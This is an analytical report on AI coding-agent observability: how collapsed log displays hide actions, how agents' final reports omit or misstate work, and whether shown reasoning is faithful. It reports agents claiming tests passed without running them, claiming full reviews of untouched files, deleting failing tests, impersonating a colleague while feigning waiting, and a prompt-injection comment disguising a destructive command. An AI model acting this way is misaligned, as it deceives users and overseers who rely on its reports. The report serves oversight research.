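A collapsed line replaces several records with a count or a category. In early 2026, Claude Code began to show lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of listing the file paths. In a project with 200 files, that line could refer to any of 1,313,400 different sets of three. Without the paths, a developer can't see that the agent has opened the wrong payment module, and so won't know to stop it.

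Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change on Hacker News. He wrote that at launch the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and its output overwhelmed people in a terminal. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month, and he reported that most users preferred it. Users could still see the paths, but only in "verbose mode", as Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for agents, also noted.

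Many of the developers who replied wanted the paths without the rest of verbose mode's output. One used the first few seconds of a run to check that the agent had picked the right part of a large codebase, then turned to other work. Another used a screen reader, which speaks every line in order, so this user couldn't skip surplus text as a sighted person can and had to choose between too little information and far too much. Cherny answered that his team had already changed verbose mode to show paths without the model's reasoning, and would remove most subagent output in the next release (subagents are agents the main agent starts to do part of the work).

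People who dislike a change are the most likely to post about it, so we can't tell from the thread how many users it harmed. Cherny also gave no figures for the majority he mentioned. But the developers' point about timing holds either way. A path that is one key press away will still be available for an investigation next week, but by the time anyone looks, it may be too late to redirect the agent.

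Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported similar losses. *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* (2026) describes a line that names the file while the agent reads it, then shrinks to the single word "Read". *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat* (2026) reports that the agent's edits were folded behind a line beginning "Worked for", which did not look clickable until the pointer was over it.

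Collapsing events can also help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the log's 201 events, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A viewer that folded the waiting into one line would make those two easier to find, but one that grouped all the agent's browser actions would hide them.

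A sensible rule is therefore to collapse steps that repeat each other or change nothing, and to give every step that changes something its own line. Software can easily misclassify shell commands, as the mislabelled deletions in Claude Code show, so it should display the command itself when the classification is uncertain.

Viewers also shorten single commands. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Code began showing multi-line commands in full when their first line is a comment, which closed what the changelog calls a "UI-spoofing vector". Before that, an attacker who had planted instructions for the agent could have put the comment "# run the tests" above a command that deletes the tests. Since October, users can't approve a call from the list of recently blocked calls unless they can read all of it, even when the only obstacle is a short terminal window.

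### Hiding types of event

AgentLens, a viewer that Salesforce describes for Agentforce traces, lets readers hide variable updates, reasoning steps, enabled tools and internal system variables. Suppose a support agent refunds 400 dollars on a 40-dollar order. The trace contains a lookup that returns 40, a variable update that sets the refund to 400, and the refund call. With variable updates hidden, a reader sees a correct lookup followed by a wrong refund, and would probably blame the model for misreading the price. If a faulty script made the update, the reader would then rewrite the prompt and leave the script unfixed.

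Filters can also select by meaning. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a viewer for agents that repair software. It divides a run into thoughts, actions and results, and people label the relations between them, such as a test result informing the next thought or an action repeating an earlier one. A reader can display only one family of relations. Showing only the productive ones could make a run that mostly repeated earlier steps look purposeful, and any labelling mistake carries over into the filtered graph. Filtering also hides the plain chronological links, so only the step numbers show the order of events.

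By default, Claude Code leaves out summaries of the model's reasoning in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Its focus mode shows only the agent's final message. According to the April 2026 changelog, Claude now writes more self-contained summaries in this mode because the user sees nothing else. The choice of display therefore affects the run itself, since it changes what the agent writes in its final message.

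With a note such as "14 variable updates hidden", a reader of the refund trace still wouldn't know that one of those updates matters, but would at least know that more happened than the two events shown.

### Putting parallel agents on one line

When several agents work at once, a viewer that lists their steps in one sequence has to choose an order. In this constructed example, two agents share a project:

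| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Starts the test suite | |
| 10:03 | | Changes the discount function |
| 10:06 | Test suite finishes with no failures | |

An agent may change a function while tests are running, and the tests may then pass. A viewer that sorts steps by finish time shows the change before the tests, so a reader would conclude that the tests covered the new version of the function. If the viewer sorts by start time, the tests come first and appear to have missed the change. Neither conclusion is safe, because some test programs load all the code at the start and others load each file when they need it. Two separate lanes with start and end times would show the overlap without implying which version the tests covered.

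Merged displays also miscount agents and confuse their states. Before version 2.1.326, Claude Code's notice of new background agents reported only two when the model had started three or more, according to the release notes that Releasebot reproduces. Stopped and failed agents could appear to be still running, or show "Done" when several had run in parallel. On a phone, a session could appear idle while its background agents were still working. Because of a bug fixed in April, a message that a user typed while viewing a running subagent was missing from the subagent's transcript and appeared under the parent agent's name.

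Errors in agent teams often pass from one agent to another, so a reader needs to know which agent did what. In the failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, an agent commonly formed a wrong belief and sent it to a second agent, which acted on it. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the user's question at the start, so the team worked on the wrong question. A viewer that showed only the team's work would make these runs look reasonable, because the mistake was in the handoff.

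### Showing a name or a status without the output

Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes a case in which the record was complete but its display was misleading. A developer at Sentry, which sells monitoring software, had built an assistant to help people plan their visit to an engineering conference. A router sent each question down one of two paths. The question "Who are some famous speakers?" went down a path with only one data tool, getTracks, which returned a single conference track with an identifier, a name, a colour and a one-line description, but no speakers.

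The assistant nevertheless answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, and added a "Founder of Stability AI" who does not exist. When the developer asked where Altman's name had come from, it claimed that getTracks had returned the speakers for each session.

The trace correctly listed getTracks under "Used Tools", so this line is neither an omission nor an invention by the two rates defined at the start. But a reader who stopped there would assume that the names came from conference data. Only the tool's output, one click further down, shows that they did not. The display is therefore unfaithful on the question that matters most to the user, whether to believe the answer.

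Sentry's developer kept the cheap model, corrected the routing, tightened the prompt and wrote an automatic check that compares every person named in an answer with the tool's output and the application's table of speakers. The check doesn't use a language model. It would catch the invented founder, but not a real speaker listed at the wrong time. The post is a vendor's account of one incident and gives no rate for such failures, but it is still good evidence because it prints the tool's full output beside the assistant's claims about it.

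A status such as "success" leaves out even more than a tool's name does. It usually means only that the call returned without an error, so the result may still be empty or useless. In Claude Code, even failed, blocked or refused commands could look successful in a collapsed line. According to the release notes for version 2.1.326, the line now adds "1 failed" or makes clear that the commands did not run. The same version changed the rewind function, which restores earlier versions of files. Rewind had reported "No code changes" after shell commands changed files that it could not restore. It now shows "Code changes unknown" where it has not tracked the changes, a case that neither "changed" nor "not changed" describes accurately.

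TraceView reduces information about a repair to one status, such as resolved or applied, and marks the run's last result PASS, FAIL or, when the outcome is unknown, UNSCORED. Readers might mistake this mark for the outcome of the last test the agent ran, because it appears on the last result but comes from separate data about the repair. Sajadi and colleagues asked five researchers to try the viewer. All rated it at least 4 out of 5 for efficiency compared with raw logs, but their ratings for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Some found that short previews of each step lacked context, while longer ones were hard to scan. The basic difficulty of condensing a log is keeping enough context while making it easy to scan, and five people's opinions are too few to settle the right balance.

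### Averaging runs into one figure

A dashboard usually reports a success rate, which records only whether each run succeeded. Wang, Wen and colleagues show how much this can leave out about failed runs. They studied failures from public collections, mainly Who&When, where people had already labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. One part of Who&When contains 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code.

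Of those 58 runs, 26 (45 per cent) crashed because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of the 26, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and the benchmark scored it. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, most often the one that browsed the web. Some of those agents may well have made mistakes before the crash, so some of the labels may be right. But a developer who relied on the labels would try to improve the browsing agent and leave the crash unfixed.

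The effect on a success rate can be large. Who&When contains only failures, so consider a constructed benchmark of 100 runs with 42 successes and 58 failures, 26 of them crashes of this kind:

Success rate over all runs = 42/100 = 42 per cent

Success rate over runs that did not crash = 42/74 ≈ 57 per cent

The lower figure suits a customer who wants to know how often the whole product works. The higher one is closer to what a researcher comparing agents wants, though using it this way assumes that crashes are no more likely on hard tasks than on easy ones. If a dashboard shows one number without the count of crashes, readers can't tell which figure they are seeing. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations report runs ended by the scaffold separately from agents' errors.

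Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs step by step. In 68 of them (72 per cent), an observation or message that contradicted the error appeared in the transcript before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), an agent received this evidence but no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

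A success rate does not show whether an agent lacked the information it needed or had it and ignored it, although the first problem calls for a better search tool and the second for a better check. It also leaves out attempts at recovery. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept its mistaken belief, and returned to the same loop in a different form.

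Sorting failed runs into categories can hide their causes. The study assigned the category "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. Sixteen of them began with a wrong decision, sixteen with a fabricated fact, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A bar chart of the categories would combine these five problems into one bar, although they have different remedies. It would also omit when the error occurred. In the Who&When runs, the error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through, so a developer who opens a failed run at its last step is likely to be far from the cause.

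The 72 per cent figure does not measure how much ignoring evidence raises the risk of failure, because the study includes no successful runs. Those might contain just as much contradictory evidence that agents ignored without harm. The annotator also knew that each run had failed, and hindsight can make an ambiguous remark look like a clear warning. The count of crashes is much more reliable because it comes from a text search of the raw logs.

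### AI models that read logs for people

Reading runs by hand is slow. Sajadi and colleagues cite a project in which two researchers labelled 14,000 pairs of thoughts, actions and results from 120 runs, and the first round alone took months. Developers therefore increasingly use language models to read runs. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout apply a model to a whole collection of transcripts to search, label or summarise them. In Sentry's simpler arrangement, a developer's own coding agent searches stored conversations and retrieves the transcript of any match, with the input and output of every tool call.

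In the study of failed runs, a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run. Wang, Wen and colleagues gave it a protocol of about four pages and asked it to fill in 38 fields per run, such as where the error entered and whether anything contradicted it. They first tried the protocol on 20 runs and revised it after Claude reported 14 points where the vocabulary did not fit. Every field that referred to a step had to give the step or line number in the transcript. Software checked the format and vocabulary of the records, but nobody measured how often people would have chosen the same labels.

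Step numbers make some mistakes in a model's summary easy to find. If the model claims that a message at step 14 contradicts the plan, a reader can open step 14 and judge without searching the whole run. But if the model overlooked a contradiction at step 20, the summary has no reference to it, so a person checking the model's work also has to read some runs in which it found nothing.

The best available evidence of the annotator's accuracy is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When. In 59 per cent of 88 runs, the annotator placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human choice. Agreement was 66 per cent on the shorter runs (median 9 steps) and 45 per cent on the longer ones (median 33 steps). Relative to chance, however, the annotator did better on the longer runs, because a random guess would land within one step about a third of the time in a run of 9 steps (3/9) and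 about 9 per cent of the time in a run of 33 (3/33).

The comparison is imperfect because people had marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while the model looked for the earliest error that led to it. The model chose an earlier step than people did in 37 runs, often because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and a later step in 11. The study also excluded seven transcripts longer than 200,000 characters, although people most need help with transcripts of that length.

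Models did worse on an older benchmark, TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), in which they must locate errors in raw agent traces. Zhao and colleagues report that leading models found only a small fraction of the errors. Models have improved considerably since then, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

An AI reader can do better if it looks beyond the transcript. AgentGUI, a dashboard by Zhao and colleagues, includes an automatic manager that splits a task into criteria and judges each one using evidence from both the transcript and the files the agent produced. They tested it with small models that had to create 15 files from a synthetic patient record. With one model, completion rose from 44 to 78 per cent after a single audit, across 50 runs. The sandbox had probably been rejecting some of this agent's files because it wrote them to the wrong kind of path,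 and the audit identified the missing files. However, the scorer checked only whether the files existed. The experiment also didn't test a second attempt without the audit, so part of the gain may come from trying again.

There is a strong case for analysing logs whenever people use a score to judge an agent. A score is evidence of an agent's ability only if the agent produced the answer, and did so by legitimate means. The score itself can't establish either, as the 25 answers written by a scaffold demonstrate. The main objection is that an AI reader adds measurement errors of its own, which matter most for rare behaviour. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs, *s* the share of those that the reader detects, and *f* the share of the other runs that it flags by mistake:

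Reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose agents tamper with their tests in 2 per cent of 1,000 runs, and the reader detects 90 per cent of these cases but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other runs. It flags 18 real cases and 49 false ones. The dashboard shows a tampering rate of 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate, even though the reader seems accurate. If developers compare two agents, one could look less honest because its writing style triggers more false alarms.

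This is a reason to check AI readers against a sample of runs that people have read, including runs without flags. It does little to justify going back to scores alone, which would have missed the crashes. Wang, Wen and colleagues were not looking for crashes but noticed them because the same ending kept turning up during annotation. They then ran a plain text search over all 184 raw transcripts in Who&When and found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the other 126 runs. Anyone with the files can repeat that search without relying on the model that first drew attention to the problem.

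## How much of its work does an agent's own report mention?

People seldom watch a run, so many read little of it except the agent's self-report, its final message about what it did. Other agents depend on such reports too. An agent that resumes a long task in a new session reads notes from the earlier session, and a subagent returns a short summary to the agent that started it.

The model chooses what goes in its self-report but not which calls go in the log, which the scaffold writes. Whatever led the model into a mistake may also lead it to report the mistake as a success. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that research on trust in automation has generally assumed that somebody designed the display, whereas an agent writes the main account of its own behaviour.

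### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work its own report covers. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls that developers recorded while using coding agents in their own projects. Claude Code accounts for 83 per cent of the sessions. For each session, they compared the plan (what the agent said it would do), the log of tool calls, and the report, using the agent's last message as the report.

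Plans and reports are prose, which can't be compared directly with tool calls, so the researchers sorted all three into six types of action: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching something from the web), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and subagents) and OTHER. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims, and cue words in the text determined the type of each step or claim. Software sorted the tool calls by tool name and command.

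They then matched each claim to at most one tool call. If a claim named a file or command, software chose the first call containing that name. They used the language model again to adjudicate the claims that these rules could not place, about half of the total.

Omission is the share of tool calls that no claim matches. The other two measures compare the order of steps using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed.

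Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / steps in the plan

Drift = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / claims in the report

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Drift, which the paper calls "repair", is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. In a constructed example, an agent plans to read a settings file, change it and run the tests. It reads two files, changes one and stops without running the tests, but reports that it changed the setting and ran them.

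| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | READ, READ, WRITE |
| Report | WRITE, EXECUTE |

Only the claim about the setting matches a tool call, so omission is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The plan and the log share READ and WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The plan contains both claims in order, but the log contains only one, so drift is (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. If the agent had reported that it read a file and changed the setting, drift would be zero.

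### One action in eleven

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6 per cent of actions, mentioning about one in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report without its log and asked it to list the actions the report implied. They scored these lists against the logs with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The mean score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

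Both results largely reflect how much shorter the reports are than the logs. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report had only four claims. Because each claim can match only one call, four claims can cover at most 7 per cent (4/59) of the calls, even if one claim describes several calls, as "I updated all twelve test files" does. The recovery score has a similar limit. A list of four correct actions would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the actual median of 0.14.

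The study also counts work as omitted when the last message leaves it out, even if that message was never meant to describe it. A session can contain several requests, and the agent may have reported on the earlier ones as it finished them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of five user messages per Claude Code session in a larger collection that includes SWE-chat. Comparing each request's tool calls with the message that followed them would be fairer and would probably give a lower omission rate.

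The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A difference this small is of little use for deciding which reports to check.

### Which omissions matter

A good summary leaves out most reads and searches. In the constructed run with the failing test, the agent made seven tool calls. If it had reported "I edited the discount function and deleted the test file", it would have omitted five of them (71 per cent) but told the user what mattered most. A report that listed every call except the deletion would have omitted only one call (14 per cent) but been far worse.

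An omission matters when the missing fact would change what the reader does next, such as whether they accept, check or undo the work. Deletions, failed tests and unfinished parts of the task usually meet this standard. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 calls that matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions, but give no separate omission rate for these calls. They make up only 0.3 per cent of the total, so the overall omission rate would barely change whether the reports mentioned all of them or none.

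A more useful measure counts specific failures. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent executed a destructive command without mentioning it. It also counts runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, and runs in which it edited files and then said almost nothing.

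An omission rate based on logged events misses work that the agent skipped, because skipped work leaves no event in the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for skipped work by asking agents to review collections of documents or code and report the scope of their review. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent's context. Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs across twelve models. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

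They had also planted defects in the files, which shows what such reports can hide:

| What the agent did and reported | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file, and their users had no such warning. These rates can't be assumed to hold for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and they made the collections large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

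### Drift toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure drift in 2,327 sessions. The median drift was zero, and 38.7 per cent of reports resembled the plan more than the log. Drift grew as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were typically closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed from them most. Correcting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the relationship.

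One possible explanation is that agents describe improvised work as if it had gone to plan. However, part of the relationship follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains every step of the plan in order, so any sequence the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, and drift can't be positive. In general, the formulas impose this limit:

Drift ≤ divergence × (steps in the plan / claims in the report)

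In the settings example, the limit is 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2, which equals the drift that occurred. Greater divergence therefore allows greater drift, whatever the agent writes.

Sorting into types could also inflate the correlation, because the types come from cue words in the plan and the report but from tool names and commands in the log. Suppose the cue words class "check the server" as READ, but the agent checks it with a shell command, which the log counts as EXECUTE. The plan and the report would then match each other but not the log, raising both divergence and drift even if the report is accurate. Correcting for length removes neither problem. A better test would replace each report with one from another session and see how much of the correlation remains. Without that test, the evidence that reports drift toward plans is suggestive but weak.

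### False claims

The adjudicator also judged whether the log supported each claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked its verdicts against hand coding of 99 claims, done without seeing the verdicts.

| Hand coding | Adjudicator: supported | Adjudicator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (36 claims) | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported (63 claims) | 37 | 26 |

The adjudicator accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. The two agreed on 56 per cent of claims, little better than chance. The adjudicator rejected 35.3 per cent of claims over the whole collection, but this figure was rightly not used to draw conclusions because agreement was so low. The adjudicator's leniency could also make omission look too low, by crediting reports with actions they did not mention. The extraction of plan steps was more reliable, with an F1 of 0.81 on 50 passages, above the threshold of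 0.75 set in advance.

In one hand-coded case, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log ended with a status check.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes, of which 22.58 per cent involved an agent misreporting its own work. In one, a developer asked for a full check of a task, and the agent replied that all ten parts were complete and the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error caused by a missing database column.

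The 22.58 per cent figure is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents' reports are false. It leaves out accurate reports, as well as false claims that nobody noticed or that developers corrected without comment. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the growth was not statistically significant within code editors alone or within command-line tools alone. Part of it may reflect the increasing number of command-line sessions in the collection, where misreporting made up 27 per cent of episodes, compared with 20 per cent in editors.

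Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a more direct estimate. They sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, whether or not anyone had complained about them. One researcher checked each report against the preceding records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 per cent). Their definition includes claims that go beyond the evidence, so some of the claims they counted may have been true. All the sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used SWE-chat, and it forms part of Tang and colleagues' data, so the three studies are not independent.

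Agents' admissions of failure appear more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, nine reports that claimed completion conflicted with the records, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure did.

### Linking claims to the log

If readers can't rely on an agent's report, a viewer can make it easier to check. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that connects an agent's claims to the recorded work behind them. It runs alongside OpenAI's Codex, copies the session's transcript and divides it into records in a repeatable way. A language model groups the records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output, and groups the evidence into phases, such as inspecting, editing and testing. It also adds labelled links. A "produces" link connects an action to a file it created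 or changed, a "checked by" link connects a change to its test, and a "supports" link connects evidence to a claim.

A reader can start at the final claim, follow its links back to a test or a changed file, and open the original record. The system also keeps what the software recorded separate from what the model inferred.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data, and the links led from its findings through a plot and tables to the source file, and also showed a failed script and its repair. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The agent mentioned one passing test run in its final status, but the graph showed two runs. The first version of the function passed its tests, then the agent added handling for missing nodes and tested that addition in a second run. A reader could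 therefore see which test covered which behaviour.

These demonstrations show that the links can be useful, but not how often they are correct. The paper includes no user study and doesn't measure missing or wrong links. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. The adjudicator accepted 37 unsupported claims, which is a good reason for that caution, although a stronger model might do better. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it detected 60 per cent of them. When they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of error they had found, it detected 87 per cent, and about 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

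Even a correct link to real evidence can't establish a claim if the evidence concerns something else. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request the user wanted to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. Another agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. In each case, a viewer could make the claim look well supported by linking it to a successful action. To judge the claim, the reader also needs to know which version, destination and conditions the evidence covers.

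Links that start from claims also miss whatever the report leaves out. In the run with the failing test, "I fixed the failing test" would link to the edit and to the last test run, which printed "0 failed", but no link would lead to the deletion. A viewer could also list every logged action that changed something and has no matching claim. This would expose the deletion, but not an upload by a child process that the log never recorded. LEDGER has the same limit because, as Kim and colleagues note, its hooks may miss some tool calls.

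Checking for omissions is especially important if developers train agents on the results. An agent that loses marks only for false claims can improve its score by claiming less. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing whether a scoring method ranks an accurate report above two other reports of the same work, one that overstates it and one that hedges so much that it hides real progress.

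## Does the reasoning on display show why the agent acted?

A developer who wants to know why an agent did something usually reads the reasoning that the viewer shows beside each step. Suppose that in the run with the failing test, the viewer shows "The discount test checks an old pricing rule, so I'll remove it" just before the deletion. If that is the real reason, the developer should check whether the test is out of date. If the agent deleted the test because that was the quickest way to stop it failing, the developer should restore the file and restrict what the agent may delete. The stated reason is equally plausible in both cases, so its plausibility is no evidence that it is faithful.

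The displayed reasoning can be wrong about why the agent acted. The provider may have replaced the chain of thought with a summary that distorts it, or the chain of thought itself may leave out what led to the action. Some tools instead translate the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) into words, but the translation may not match the computation either.

### Summaries in place of the chain of thought

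*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer give developers the chain of thought as readable text, because they want to stop competitors from training models on it and because it can contain sensitive information. Anthropic and OpenAI instead return a summary, typically written by a cheaper model. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a test on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, reports that the summaries for OpenAI's models are often empty. The researchers scored only the final answers because they considered the summaries too unreliable to judge.

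Other providers show more. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing the full reasoning both to developers and in their own apps, as of March 2026. It also lists Anthropic as giving developers the full text, citing Claude Opus 4. Panfilov and colleagues describe only summaries from Anthropic. Their account is probably the better guide to what developers get now, because it is later and covers newer Claude models.

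The disagreement may come from the name of a data field. *When the Chain Breaks* counts reasoning as raw when the provider returns the model's text in a dedicated field, such as "thinking", but a field with that name can also hold a summary. A viewer that uses the field's name as a label would present another model's summary as the agent's own thinking.

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with the hidden reasoning behind them. On programming problems, the summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the reasoning. Length alone doesn't show how much a reader loses, since reasoning is often repetitive. The researchers therefore also inspected 18 pairs of summary and reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students.

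In 9 of the 18 Opus pairs, the hidden reasoning gave the answer before deriving it. In eight of those nine, the summary did too. Panfilov and colleagues treat the ninth as an exception, though its summary also opens with the answer, 293. That summary differs in one phrase, with "Let me set up coordinates" where the hidden reasoning had "Let me verify by computing". The same calculation followed in both, but someone reading only the summary could think the answer came from the calculation, when the calculation was a check.

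Two other errors were worse. In one Opus pair, the model half-remembered an area as 225 in its hidden reasoning, followed by a question mark, then dropped this value and calculated the correct one, 507√3. The summary gave the area as 225, without the question mark, two sentences before the correct value. This is an invention by the definition used for viewers, because the model never asserted that value. In a pair from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 in its hidden reasoning and reduced the fraction to 128/693. The summary contained no mathematics and covered only the last few lines, about how to format the reply.

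These cases prove that summaries can mislead, but the sample is too small and narrow to show how often they do. The model also seems to have remembered some answers to a public competition, which it could not do when repairing a new fault in private code. Panfilov and colleagues kept only pairs in which the length of the hidden text came within 5 per cent of the provider's token count. That makes large gaps unlikely, but it can't confirm every word.

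The nine Opus pairs also show why access to the full chain of thought would not be enough to explain the agent's actions. A derivation that comes after the answer can't be the original source of that answer, although it may have confirmed it.

### The hint test

The most common way to find out whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the model is the hint test. A tester asks the same question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the cue changes the model's answer to B, the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions relying on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual scoring, which ignores every case in which the model does not switch to the hinted answer:

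Mention rate = switches where the reasoning credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

A language model usually judges whether the reasoning attributes the answer to the hint. A keyword search would take less compute, but it would also count reasoning that mentions the hint only to check an answer reached another way.

The same test works for an agent's actions. In a constructed example, a tester adds a note to the project saying that old tests can be deleted, then runs the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. The agent deletes a test in 24 runs with the note and 4 without. It mentions the note in its reasoning in 5 of the 24, a rate of 21 per cent. But about 4 of those 24 deletions would probably have happened without the note, so complete reasoning would credit the note in only about 20. The corrected rate is 5/20, or 25 per cent. If a note has only a weak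 effect, most of the deletions may be due to chance, and the uncorrected rate is then a poor measure of how often the agent discloses the note's influence.

In Hagar's experiment, a hidden memory changed the sources that models cited. This amounts to the first half of a hint test. The second half would be to check whether the models' reasoning mentioned the memory.

Turpin and colleagues used such cues in 2023 and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

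Training a model to reason seems to make its displayed reasoning more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without such training. However, the test used only one kind of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with its user. The paper also describes a study in which the reasoning was still frequently unfaithful on ordinary prompts with no planted hints. All of these models are now old. The best recent evidence about a leading model is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which includes a version of the hint test.

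### Reasoning that the task requires

A chain of thought fails the hint test if it omits the hint's influence, even though it can still be accurate about everything else. Suppose the remark about the professor makes the model examine option B first, and it then finds a sound argument for B. The chain of thought contains the argument but not the reason the model started with B. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

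If the displayed reasoning omits what influenced the agent, a reader can still check the argument to see whether B is correct, but can't tell from that reasoning whether an outsider's note led the agent to delete a file.

Reasoning is most informative when the model could not have completed the task without it. A language model can do only limited computation before it writes each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and then read it back. If a calculation takes more steps than the model can perform internally, it has to write some of them down.

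Testers can find out whether a model depends on its written reasoning by editing it. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes into them. Suppose an agent prices three items at 40 dollars each with a 15 per cent discount, and writes that the subtotal is 120. The tester changes 120 to 130 and lets the model continue. If the final price becomes 110.50, the model used the written subtotal. If it remains 102, the model got the subtotal from somewhere else, or noticed the error and corrected it.

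*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses inserted errors in this way and links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty. On easier tasks, some of the text may have no effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which models kept writing reasoning long after settling on an answer.

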